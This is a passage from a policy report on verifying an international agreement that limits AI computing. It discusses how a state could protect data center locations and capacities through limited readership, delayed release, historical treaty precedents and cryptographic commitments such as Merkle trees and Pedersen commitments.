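| People with access | Yearly chance for each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in ten years |
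|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Giving site details to a fifth as many people reduces the risk of a leak as much as making each reader a fifth as likely to leak them, and it is much easier to verify.

The table leaves out former employees, who take what they remember with them. The OPCW limits most employees to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. With 50 posts and the same limit, about seven people would leave each year, so after ten years roughly 120 people would have read the file. OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, and a data center could easily still be at the same address when those agreements expire. The annex forbids former employees to disclose confidential information even after that.

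The inspectorate could divide the 50 readers into five teams of ten and give each team the file for one region. The chance of at least one leak would still be 22 percent a year, but one leak would reveal six sites instead of thirty. If leaks were independent, the chance that all five files leaked in the same year would be less than one in a million.

However, a foreign intelligence service that wanted to know which site in region 5 was doing an important training run would focus on recruiting one of the ten people who covered that region. Dividing the file therefore protects much better against a careless or resentful employee than against planned recruitment. State A's best protection against recruitment is to keep the site's current work out of the file.

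### Stealing the register

A hacker can steal the whole register without recruiting an insider, and hackers have already targeted inspectorates. The IAEA said in 2012 that intruders had stolen contact details from one of its old servers. In 2018 the Dutch government said it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. Russia denied the accusation. Neither incident is known to have exposed a state's declarations.

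The inspectorate could keep the register on computers without a network connection and retrieve each region's file only to plan a visit. It could also store addresses separately. One database would list sites by code number, with their chip counts and inspection history, and a second database in another building would match the code numbers to addresses. The OPCW annex similarly requires staff to store information in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as effective verification allows.

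Code numbers, like regional totals, protect similar sites better than distinctive ones. A thief who stole only the first database would recognize region 1's giant campus by its capacity, but could not match region 5's six inspection histories to their buildings.

Encryption adds protection if no single person holds the key. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a way to split a key in 1979. In the simplest version the key is a number, say 7, and the inspectorate draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that height. If the line's secret slope is 3, it passes through the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), and each of three officials receives one point. Any two officials can draw the line and read off 7. One official alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that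 wraps around, so that a point doesn't hint at the key's size.)

Using a curve instead of a line lets the inspectorate require three officials out of five to open the file. If a hacker has a 2 percent chance of obtaining each official's share in a year, and the chances are independent, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 1 in 13,000. The scheme protects the file in storage, but once three officials have opened it to plan an inspection, anyone who controls the computer they are using can read it too. An inspectorate could reduce this risk further by holding records that it cannot read until an inspection begins.

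### What rival governments can no longer check

If only the inspectorate receives site details, rivals cannot compare the declaration with their own intelligence. For instance, a rival that has found 31 likely AI data centers in State A by satellite cannot tell which of them, if any, are missing from the declaration.

Nuclear inspections show how much this comparison matters. According to Baker, the IAEA originally focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, which now relies partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In many states, inspectors can also visit suspected sites more easily. An AI inspectorate would need such tips too, but agencies would have to supply them without seeing State A's declaration.

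Rivals would also have to trust the inspectorate's findings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for treaties between two states. They argue that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to want independent verification regardless, and accept that the agreement they propose could leak sensitive information. The historical pattern is limited evidence that an inspectorate would satisfy these two countries, because the comparable treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on the two sides inspecting each other.

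The inspectorate could make its verdicts more convincing by publishing how uncertain they are. Daley suggests a similar approach for tests of verification technology, in which a panel trusted by both sides would keep the methods confidential but release its conclusions and the range of uncertainty. For State A, the inspectorate might report that it had visited 28 of the declared sites, found no missing chips in its samples, and would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden site of 100,000 chips. A rival could judge whether that was good enough without learning where the sites are.

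### Submitting a suspected location

After UNSCOM, inspectors and governments argued about how much information inspectors should share with intelligence agencies. The 1999 UN panel, as quoted by the Acronym Institute, wanted the relationship to be "one-way only," with agencies giving information and receiving none. The Institute for Science and International Security called this restriction shortsighted. It argued that inspectors need feedback from governments, and that controlled two-way sharing had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s.

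A compromise is for the inspectorate to tell the rival only "discrepancy" or "no discrepancy." The rival submits a location, its evidence and an estimate of capacity. An analyst at the inspectorate compares these with State A's declaration. If State A declared no site there, the inspectorate uses images, power records or a visit to find out what the building is before it answers.

Suppose the rival submits the seventh large building it has found in region 1. It thinks the building has a 50 percent chance of being a declared AI site, a 40 percent chance of being a cryptocurrency mine, and a 10 percent chance of being an undeclared AI site. If the inspectorate is always right, an answer of "no discrepancy" rules out only an undeclared AI site. The chance of a declared AI site rises from 50 to 56 percent, and the chance of a mine from 40 to 44 percent. The rival learns that State A is not cheating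 there, but almost nothing that would help it choose a target. If the inspectorate had answered that the building was on the list, the rival would have been certain that it held AI chips.

A quick reply from the inspectorate would reveal that a building was on the list, because an analyst can match a declared site in minutes, whereas identifying an unknown building may take weeks. The inspectorate should therefore answer all submissions on fixed dates, perhaps once a quarter. It should also inspect a few other places in the same weeks, because the rival might detect inspectors' visits by satellite.

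A rival could also work out a site's declared capacity by submitting repeated estimates. Suppose the inspectorate reports a discrepancy whenever an estimate differs from the declared capacity by more than 30 percent. For a site declared at 250,000, it would report one for any estimate below 175,000. A rival that started with a range of 100,000 to 250,000 and halved it with each estimate could locate that threshold to within 5,000 in five estimates, which would reveal the declared capacity to within about 7,000. Accepting only one estimate per site each year would make this too slow to be useful.

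The rival takes a risk too, because each submission reveals something about its intelligence. If inspectors turn up at a disguised building a month after the rival's satellite passed over it, State A may work out how the rival found it and hide the next one better. State A would learn even more from a leak at the inspectorate. The rival may therefore hold back its best information, which is the most likely to expose a hidden site.

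An inspectorate also needs to recognize bad tips. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspections in Iraq before the 2003 war, said in the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating Inspections* that he wanted no intelligence data until he had hired his own intelligence expert. He later said that British and American tips had led to finds in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction, according to PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors*. He nevertheless thought that inspectors in a closed society needed help from defectors and intelligence agencies, and had to analyze what they received critically, according to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

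The rival can submit only the locations of buildings it already suspects, so this check does not reveal hidden sites it has missed. The check also does not let the rival catch an inspectorate that answers "no discrepancy" out of carelessness or political pressure. A rival that worries about either problem will eventually want to see the list itself, and State A may be more willing to show it once the details are out of date.

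## Releasing details late or to fewer readers

State A can decide separately when to release each detail and who may read it. For example, it could tell the inspectorate about a training run before the run starts and tell other governments a year after it ends. A delay protects a site only if the information goes out of date before an attacker gets it. Limiting the readers still leaves the site exposed to those readers and to anyone who gets a copy from them.

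### How quickly each detail goes out of date

If a detail stays useful to an attacker for *L* days and State A releases it after *D* days, the share of its useful life that remains is

1 − *D*/*L*

or nothing if *D* is longer than *L*. The table applies a delay of 180 days to some details of a data center. The useful lives are rough guesses.

| Detail | Useful life to an attacker | Share left after 180 days |
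|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 20 years | 98% |
| Power and cooling layout | 10 years | 95% |
| Capacity and chip types | 4 years | 88% |
| Dates of a 90-day training run | 90 days | none |
| A backup generator out of service | 60 days | none |
| Date and route of a chip delivery | 7 days | none |

A data center's coordinates are almost as useful for targeting after a delay, because the site stays where it is until it closes. Delay works much better for events such as training runs, because a rival that learns in August about a run that ended in May can no longer interrupt it.

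A delayed report can still help an attacker if the event it describes has lasting effects. If a damaged transformer takes 300 days to replace, a report released after 180 days leaves an attacker four months to exploit the weakness. A report of a chip delivery is no use to a hijacker once the trucks have arrived, but it still reveals chips that will add to the site's capacity for years. Old reports can also reveal a routine. If State A starts a large run in region 5 every February, a rival with three years of late reports can guess when the next one will begin.

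### How much delay an agreement can tolerate

Other states can stop a violation only if

reporting delay + inspection time + response time < time the violation takes

Suppose State A carries out a prohibited training run at a region 5 site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The run takes 90 days, and the inspectorate receives each day's records 180 days later. State A is unlikely to label the run as prohibited, but inspectors could compare its records with power data and the chips' own logs. They cannot start until day 180, 90 days after the run ends. If they need 20 days to confirm the violation and governments need 30 to respond, the response comes on day 230. By then State A has had the finished model for 140 days and could have copied it anywhere. Daley writes that a system this slow gives governments information about a violation but no warning of it.

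The run can be stopped before it ends only if the reporting delay is shorter than 90 − 20 − 30 = 40 days. That delay also includes the interval between reports. If State A reports every 90 days and takes 10 days to compile each report, an event just after one cutoff goes unreported for 100 days.

State A could also shorten the run by using more chips. At one of its 250,000-chip sites, the same work would take about 36 days if it divided evenly among the chips. Inspection and response alone take 50 days in this example, so even same-day reporting would be too late, and the agreement would have to speed up those two steps. Daley recommends gathering evidence from the chips during training, giving inspectors a rapid way to challenge a suspicious run, and setting graduated consequences, such as tighter inspection or a loss of market access. Article XI of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues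 gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Even those deadlines are slow compared with the draft's limit on training. The 90-day run would perform about 7.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is about 770 times the limit. The same site could reach the limit in under three hours. No periodic report could arrive in time, so the draft has to rely on continuous monitoring.

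A cap on chip holdings can work with much longer reporting delays. If State A needs 540 days to build and fill a campus that would take it over the cap, a reporting delay of 180 days still leaves other states 360 days to respond before State A exceeds it.

Only readers who have to act on the details need them promptly. Releasing them to the public years later doesn't weaken enforcement. Governments that impose penalties need the inspectorate's finding promptly, but they can wait for the training schedule behind it. They can still check the inspectorate's work when the schedule arrives, because satellite operators keep old images. For example, a rival government that learns in 2030 about a training run in March 2028 can use those images to check how much heat the site gave off that month.

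### What each group of readers would see

State A could combine delay with three groups of readers. The table shows one way to do it.

| Detail | Public | Other parties to the agreement | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | rounded, every quarter | rounded, every quarter | exact, every quarter |
| Regional totals | after a year | every quarter | every quarter |
| Addresses | after the site closes | after the site closes | at once |
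| Serial numbers | never | never | at once |
| Power and cooling layout | never | never | on site only |
| Dates and size of a training run | a year after it ends | three months after it ends | before it starts |
| Chips lost in an attack or accident | never | never | within days |
| Findings on compliance | at once | at once | at once |

The column for other parties matters most, because State A's main rivals would probably belong to the agreement. They would then be entitled to any detail in that column, even if State A kept it from the public. Withholding a detail from the public can still protect State A against terrorists and states outside the agreement.

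Withholding details from the public and the other parties works only if the inspectorate keeps them secret. The inspectorate would need handling rules like those of the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, because a leak would give the public and the other parties the same details it holds.

### What START I and New START kept from the public

Under START I, Washington and Moscow told each other far more than they told the public. The treaty's Memorandum of Understanding required each side to supply diagrams of its inspectable sites within 30 days of signing, according to a copy published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Under the treaty's notification rules, also published by FAS, a side that notified the other of a new facility had to send the diagram within 48 hours.

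The public had to wait much longer. The US State Department's 1994 annex *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* sorts 153 kinds of notification by what the receiving side may publish.

| Rule for publication | Kinds of notification | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | weapons lost by accident or disabled beyond repair, identifiers of mobile missiles, missile flight tests |
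| After three months | 100 | six-monthly updates of the data, new facilities, the start of work on a missile silo |
| After three months, unless the state that supplied the information objects | 29 | departures of mobile launchers, bomber exercises |

The annex forbids publication of coordinates in every case, even when the rest of a notification is releasable.

The three months start when the activity ends, and an AI agreement should copy this. If the dates of State A's 200-day training run were released 90 days after it started, an attacker would have 110 days to interrupt it. If the delay starts when the run ends, no attacker can learn of the run from the declaration in time to interrupt it. The permanent ban on publishing losses would also suit data centers, since reports of destroyed chips help an attacker judge the damage.

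FAS's *New START Data Exchange* reports that the two governments publicly released aggregate numbers twice a year between 1994 and 2009, while the data they exchanged stayed classified. New START, the successor treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side to publish information about its own forces and the overall totals for both. It barred them from publishing coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers of individual weapons unless both sides agreed.

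When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sending Russia its detailed data too, but it still published its own numbers of deployed warheads, launchers and missiles that May. Teasdale describes this in *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension*. State A could likewise keep publishing its national total if an AI agreement broke down. Without inspections, though, other states could check that total only against outside evidence.

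The two sides protected this information mainly from everyone else, so neither treaty is a precedent for hiding a data center from a rival.

### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan go further in an agreement signed on December 31, 1988, which bars them from attacking each other's nuclear installations and requires them to exchange the sites' latitude and longitude every January 1. Neither country publishes its list. They made their 35th consecutive exchange on January 1, 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *India and Pakistan continue over 30-year practice of nuclear facility list exchange* (2026), even though they had fought for four days the previous May.

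That fighting led to speculation that India had struck Kirana Hills, a Pakistani nuclear facility. General Anil Chauhan, formerly India's most senior military officer, denied in August 2026 that India had targeted it. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports his explanation that India sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it looks for a target, to find radars near the city of Sargodha, and that it may have hit the site by accident. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Pakistan's list included Kirana Hills, and so whether the pledge covered it.

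The exchange is better evidence for such a pledge than the UN's list of hospitals in Syria, because it has lasted through a real conflict without a confirmed deliberate attack on a listed site. But the pledge may explain little of this restraint. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border. A rival that bombed one of State A's data centers would not face that radiation risk.

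A pledge that covers only listed sites gives State A a reason to list its sites, including small, lawful ones it might otherwise leave out. It would do little to make State A declare a site built for prohibited training, because secrecy is that site's best protection. The 1988 agreement has no inspections to find omitted sites.

The MIRI draft would make a full pledge impossible because its Article XII allows states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb AI hardware when they have credible evidence of prohibited work. The attacker must publish its reasons and targets, and the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. A rival that wanted to cripple State A's lawful computing could claim to have such evidence, and the Council could reject the claim only after the site had been attacked.

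### Chemical accident data in reading rooms

The United States has tried to keep information public but hard to collect in bulk. The law requires facilities that handle large amounts of very dangerous chemicals to estimate how far a release could spread and whom it could harm. More than 15,000 facilities had to file plans containing these estimates with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which intended to put them on the internet.

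The FBI and intelligence officials objected that posting the accident estimates online would let anyone in the world search anonymously for the best factory to attack. According to the Federal Register's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), the EPA posted the risk management plans without the estimates. In August 1999, Congress exempted the estimates from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year and ordered the government to assess the risks and benefits of releasing them.

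The risk assessment found that posting some of the estimates would make terrorism or other crime more likely. The benefits assessment found that publication would probably lead to fewer and less severe accidents. It relied on an existing public register of toxic emissions. Factories that the press had singled out as the worst polluters cut their emissions much more than others. Critics credited economic incentives and other regulations for most of the cuts, and the government agreed that several factors had contributed. Neither assessment quantified the risk or the benefit.

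The compromise, issued in August 2000, is still in force. *Public Access*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires at least 50 reading rooms to hold paper copies of the estimates. Visitors must show photo identification and sign in. They may see the estimates for up to ten facilities a month from anywhere in the country, as well as those for the area where they live or work, but they cannot copy the pages by machine. Less sensitive items, such as the wind speed assumed in an estimate, are online, and people can use a web tool to check whether an address might lie in a danger zone.

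The limit of ten estimates a month makes it slow to compare targets. One person would need 125 years to read the estimates for 15,000 facilities. The same limit would be useless for State A's thirty sites, because one person could read the estimates for all of them in three months. It also doesn't stop an attacker from reading about a factory they have already picked.

Reading rooms also make the information harder for everyone else to use. The benefits assessment found that easy access was important for people to act on the estimates, but residents with no local office that shows the estimates may have to travel to a federal reading room. Data centers raise similar concerns, because neighbors and fire crews have good reasons to ask about fuel tanks, batteries and water use. State A could give local fire crews what they need for their own district without publishing a national list.

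The dispute is active again. In March 2024 the EPA launched an online tool with information about the chemical facilities, then removed it in April 2025. The Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters argues in *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025) that online access saves lives. In February 2026 the EPA proposed a broader revision of the chemical safety rules that includes changes to the tool. In comments on the proposal, the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI, 2026) disputes the agency's argument about terrorism and says that residents, workers and emergency crews need the information. According to the EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, updated in July 2026, the reading rooms are open, the tool is offline and the final rule is pending.

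Removing the tool did not take information about the facilities off the internet. According to Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, the coalition added a map to its own website showing where the facilities are and how close they are to schools and hospitals. If State A publishes its addresses and later withdraws them, it should expect others to keep them available. It can give more readers access to a detail at any time, but it cannot reliably restrict access again afterwards.

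### Declaring the largest sites first

State A cannot take back what it declares, so it may prefer to declare its sites in stages and see whether other states keep their side of the agreement. *If Anyone Builds It*, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, suggests that states declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later.

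For State A, the first stage would cover the four sites of 250,000, which a rival with satellites has almost certainly found already. Inspectors could start with these four sites instead of all 30. The other 26 would follow by day 40, including the six in region 5, which have exactly 100,000 each and are just too small for the first stage.

The same website warns that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Suppose State A trucks the chips out of one of its 20,000-chip sites before day 40, then declares 29 sites and 1,980,000 H100-equivalents. Every entry is correct, and the missing 1 percent is too small to detect from chip sales. Inspectors who had received the full list on the first day could have gone to the building and found it empty.

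Scher and colleagues describe a much faster timetable, in which authorities register every cluster above 10,000 on the first day. They argue for starting with the largest clusters because these reach the training limit soonest and are easiest to find. The table uses their computing rates to show how many times a cluster just below each size could reach the 10<sup>24</sup>-operation limit before its deadline.

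| Timetable | Cluster just below | Deadline | Times it could reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10,000 | day 10 | about 9 |
| Scher and colleagues | 1,000 | day 100 | about 9 |
| Scher and colleagues | 100 | year 2 | about 6 |
| If Anyone Builds It | 100,000 | day 40 | about 340 |

The faster timetable gives smaller clusters more time, roughly in proportion to how slowly they compute. The 40-day version leaves some very powerful clusters unregistered for weeks. Scher and colleagues would also send domestic and international staff to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, and use aircraft to watch for suspicious activity. A new inspectorate may not be able to cover thirty sites on the first day, but guarding the exits takes less expertise than checking what the chips are doing.

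A state that plans to cheat would probably not wait for the agreement to take effect. It could start hiding chips during the negotiations, which might last for years, so the extra 40 days mainly help a state that decides to cheat late. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement begins.

Countries can also disclose more in stages as trust grows. Scher and colleagues describe one such path, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend. In it, the United States and China first make limited declarations about chips. In the second stage, they exchange confidential annual reports that include data center locations and capacities, and notify each other of major training runs, while other countries voluntarily report only their number of large data centers. Binding limits follow in the third stage and the full agreement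 in the fourth.

This order gives a rival the addresses and training dates before any limit or inspection is in place. The training dates are the greater danger, so State A would do better to exchange totals first, then regional figures, and withhold training schedules until an inspectorate exists to receive them.

Whatever order State A releases details in, it can still change those it has not yet declared. Freezing chip shipments from the first day would help, as would immediately declaring a national total that later declarations must match. But State A could still rewrite its unreleased entries to agree with what inspectors had found so far. To prevent that, it would have to commit to the whole list on the first day while keeping most of it unread. Cryptography offers a way to do this without giving anyone the list.

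## Committing to site details with cryptography

State A could complete all thirty site entries on the first day, calculate a short code from them, and publish only the code. Nobody could work out the entries from the code. When State A later showed an inspector one entry, the inspector could use the code to check that State A had not rewritten it. The published code is called a cryptographic commitment, and revealing an entry behind it is called an opening.

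### From encrypted tank lists to short codes

The idea dates from at least the end of the Cold War. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, proposed it for a treaty limiting tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons. Every battalion would list its weapons by serial number each day, encrypt the list (scramble it with a secret key), and have the encrypted copy sent to the other alliance. When inspectors chose a battalion, they would receive its unencrypted list and its key. They would then encrypt the list and compare the result with the copy they already held. Each battalion could use a different key, so revealing one key would not expose the other battalions' lists. Garwin expected each alliance to have about 60,000 of these weapons, and estimated the daily traffic for one alliance at about 6 megabytes.

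Garwin (2001), in *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement*, recalls that very few decision makers would consider exchanging encrypted lists of all their warheads, because they feared that the lists might somehow become readable. His 1990 paper had already suggested deleting so many characters from the encrypted list that it no longer held enough information to reconstruct the original. The remaining characters would still be enough to check an unencrypted list against. By 2001 he recommended using a hash function for this.

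The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) explains why states should exchange sealed records early. Detailed lists are harder to fake than totals, but states are willing to share details only after years of building trust, when it is too late to check what happened in those years. If they exchange sealed records from the start, they can open the old ones later and compare them with everything learned since. Fetter (2003), in *Stockpile declarations*, suggests opening national totals first, then totals for each weapon type and facility, then a sample of individual items.

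### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a record of any length into a code of fixed length. The same record always produces the same code, and a tiny change to the record produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a US government standard, turns "hello" into a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can compute the code in a fraction of a second, without a key.

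To commit to a record, State A hashes it and publishes the code. This works only if the commitment has two properties:

- **Hiding:** nobody can work out the record from the code.
- **Binding:** State A cannot find a different record that gives the same code.

Many possible records share each code, because records can be longer than codes. The commitment is binding only if nobody can find two records with the same code. With a 256-bit code, someone trying records at random would need about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts to find such a pair. Even if State A's chips could compute each hash in a single operation, which is far faster than is possible, all 2,000,000 H100-equivalents together would need more than five billion years.

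Finding a record that matches one particular code would take even more attempts, about 2<sup>256</sup>. But an attacker needs far fewer if the record could plausibly contain only a few things.

### Why each record needs a random number

A site entry is easy to guess. State A covers 625,000 square kilometers, or about 236,000 map squares of the size that Philippe and colleagues use for North Korea. If an entry contains only a square and a capacity, rounded to the nearest thousand and no higher than 250,000, there are about 59 million possible entries. An attacker with a laptop that computes a million hashes a second could try them all in a minute and find the one that matches the published code.

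State A can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it:

code = H(random number, record)

H stands for the hash function. The attacker now has to guess the random number as well as the entry. If State A generates the number with the equivalent of 256 coin tosses, there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible numbers for every entry. State A keeps the number secret until it opens the record. The inspector then needs the number to recalculate the code.

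Every record needs its own random number. If all 30 records shared one, opening a single record would reveal that number and let an attacker guess the other 29. Separate numbers also give identical records different codes, so an attacker can't tell from the codes that the records match.

### One leaf for every map square

Publishing thirty separate codes would reveal that State A has thirty sites. A single code for the whole declaration would hide the number, but State A would have to open everything at once. Philippe and colleagues avoid both problems with a design they call an escrow, after the practice of depositing something to be released later. They developed it for the case of North Korea. The United States has demanded a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea has reason to fear that the list would help the United States attack those sites. *Cryptographic Escrow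 of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had earlier explored an escrow for warhead inventories.

North Korea would build the escrow in five steps:

1. It lays a grid over the map, with squares one arc-minute on each side.
2. It converts each square's column and row numbers into binary and joins them. Column 420 is 110100100 and row 360 is 101101000, so the square's label is 110100100101101000.
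3. It writes a record for every square. The record either describes a site or states that there is none. North Korea adds a random number and hashes the result to make a code called a leaf.
4. It hashes the leaves together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one code remains. This code is the root.
5. It publishes the root.

The structure is a Merkle tree. A square's label gives the route from the root to its leaf, with each 0 or 1 showing which of the two branches to take.

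The grid for North Korea spans seven degrees of longitude and six of latitude, so it has 7 × 6 × 60<sup>2</sup> = 151,200 squares. Each label has 18 bits, enough for 262,144 leaves. Philippe and colleagues expect North Korea to declare only 100 to 200 sites, so more than 99.8 percent of the squares would be empty. The root would be 256 or 512 bits long, short enough to write on a piece of paper. If State A numbered its 236,000 squares consecutively, they would also fit in an 18-bit tree.

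Including the empty squares hides the number of sites. It also lets State A prove that it did not declare a site at a particular place. With a list of only real sites, State A would have to open the whole list to prove this. Each square has just one leaf, so State A cannot prepare two contradictory answers in case a rival asks about a suspicious building there.

### Proving one site out of four

A smaller tree shows how State A can open one entry and keep the others hidden. This one contains only its four sites of 250,000 H100-equivalents:

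```
              Root
            /      \
          A          B
        /   \      /   \
      L1    L2   L3    L4
```

L1 to L4 are the leaves, each made from a site's entry and its random number. A is the hash of L1 and L2, B is the hash of L3 and L4, and the root is the hash of A and B. Everyone already has the root.

To prove what it declared for site 4, State A gives an inspector the site's entry, its random number, L3 and A. The inspector then makes three calculations:

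1. She hashes the random number and the entry to get L4.
2. She hashes L3 and L4 to get B.
3. She hashes A and B, and compares the result with the published root.

If State A had changed the capacity from 250,000 to 200,000, L4 would be different, and so would B and the root. To hide the change, State A would have to find different inputs that gave the same code, which binding rules out.

The inspector learns nothing about the other three sites. She has L3, but she can't test guesses against it without site 3's random number. A combines two leaves and reveals no more. (The caption of a similar diagram by Philippe and colleagues omits the code that corresponds to A, but the inspector cannot reach the root without it.)

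Doubling the number of leaves adds one code to the proof. Thirty sites would need five codes, and the full map would need 18, which take up 576 bytes.

### Layers within an entry

State A may want to reveal a site's address before its capacity. Philippe and colleagues allow for this by nesting one record inside another. In their example, the outer record for a weapons store gives its type, coordinates and status, plus the hash of an inner record that lists the warheads and missiles. A data center's entry could have three layers:

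| Layer | Contents | When State A opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | coordinates, status, hash of the middle layer | before inspectors travel to the site |
| Middle | capacity, chip models, code for the list of serial numbers, hash of the inner layer | when inspectors arrive |
| Inner | power and cooling layout | on site, if inspectors need it |

Every layer needs its own random number. Otherwise, someone who has seen the outer layer could find a capacity by trying a few hundred values.

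The serial numbers can have their own Merkle tree. At a site with 250,000 chips, 18 codes are enough to prove that one serial number was on the list. Inspectors can therefore check a random sample of chips against a list that State A fixed in advance, without receiving the whole list.

### Proving when State A made the record

Publishing a root proves that the records existed by that date, but they could be much older. Philippe and colleagues therefore add a random number supplied by someone else. If the inspectorate announces a number on January 1 and State A publishes a root containing it on January 10, State A must have made the commitment between those dates rather than resubmitting last year's codes. It could still have copied last year's chip counts into the new records, so the number does not prove that anyone recounted the chips.

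For repeated declarations, State A would sign each new root together with a hash of the previous signed commitment. The commitments then form a chain, so State A cannot replace an old one without breaking the links that follow it.

### Hash functions for states that distrust each other

A government may suspect that a rival's national standard contains a hidden weakness. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) deals with this by hashing each record with both SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, and joining the two codes end to end. A cheat would have to find two different records that produce the same codes under both functions, so the combined code is binding if either function is.

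A weakness in one function can compromise hiding, although they claim that it does not affect the overall security. If one of the codes leaked part of the record, the joined code would leak it too. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate ways of combining hash functions, which preserve each property as long as one of the functions has it. State A would need one of these if its main worry was that a foreign standard might reveal its addresses.

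### Proving that hidden capacities add up

Suppose State A publishes a root and declares a total of 2,000,000 H100-equivalents. Other states cannot tell from the root whether the hidden entries add up to that total. State A can prove that they do, without opening any entry, by using additive commitments, which let anyone add hidden numbers together.

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published a well-known version in 1991. To commit to a capacity *v* with a random number *r*, State A calculates

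C = *g*<sup>*v*</sup> × *h*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. It then divides by a fixed prime number and keeps only the remainder. Multiplying two commitments adds the capacities inside them, because *g*<sup>3</sup> × *g*<sup>2</sup> = *g*<sup>5</sup>.

The table shows a small example with *g* = 2, *h* = 3 and the prime number 23.

| | Capacity | Random number | Calculation | Commitment |
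|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 3 | 4 | 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>4</sup> = 648 | 4 |
| Site 2 | 2 | 5 | 2<sup>2</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> = 972 | 6 |
| Both | 5 | 9 | 2<sup>5</sup> × 3<sup>9</sup> = 629,856 | 1 |

State A publishes the commitments 4 and 6, the total capacity of 5, and the sum of the random numbers, 9. A checker multiplies 4 by 6 to get 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The checker gets the same remainder from the published sums, and so knows that the total is right without learning the individual capacities.

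A commitment made with numbers this small is not binding. Dividing 2<sup>8</sup> by 23 leaves a remainder of 3, and State A could use this relation between *g* and *h* to claim a different capacity when it opens a commitment. Real systems can use primes hundreds of digits long and choose *g* and *h* so that nobody knows how they are related.

State A would publish one commitment per site and show that the product of these commitments is a commitment to the total, 2,000,000. To hide the number of sites, it could add filler entries with zero capacity, much as the National Research Council suggests filler records to hide the number of weapons. Each commitment would also have to appear in its site's entry in the Merkle tree. Otherwise, State A could use one set of capacities for the total and show inspectors another.

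State A could still cheat with a negative number. If the capacities of its real sites added up to 2,100,000, it could invent a site with a capacity of −100,000 and prove a total of 2,000,000. A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden number lies between two limits. State A writes each capacity in binary, commits to each digit separately, and proves that each digit is either 0 or 1 without revealing which. It then shows that the digits, multiplied by their place values, add up to the committed capacity. With twenty digits, the capacity must be between 0 and 1,048,575.

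Another method is a sum tree, a Merkle tree that pairs each code with the total capacity beneath it. The root would show 2,000,000. However, State A would reveal other sites' capacities whenever it opened an entry. In the four-site tree, proving site 4 would reveal that site 3 holds 250,000 and that sites 1 and 2 together hold 500,000. Each opening also checks the additions along only one path. Replacing the visible totals with additive commitments, each with a range proof, would stop the leak.

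The same methods work for regional totals, such as the 600,000 in region 5. State A could also prove that its hidden total is within a cap of 3,000,000 by showing that 3,000,000 minus that total is not negative. It would then publish no figure but would still be committed to an exact total, which inspectors could later ask it to reveal.

Publishing a proven total can make State A more vulnerable to attack. Fetter warns that an attacker who had located some warheads might be emboldened to strike after learning from a declaration that there were no others. A rival that had located all thirty of State A's sites could likewise be more confident that there were no others that would survive an attack.

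### Proving that changes follow the rules

A root describes State A's holdings on one date, but operators keep installing, moving and scrapping chips. Perry and Zhukov designed a system for changing records of nuclear warheads. Each warhead has a "passport", and its owner adds a row whenever it moves, repairs or dismantles the warhead. The row lists the time, place, status, operation and staff involved. The owner hashes each field with a separate random number, combines the hashes in a small Merkle tree, and sends the root to the other country. It can later reveal the location without revealing the time. Nested layers are less flexible because State A has to open them from the outside in.

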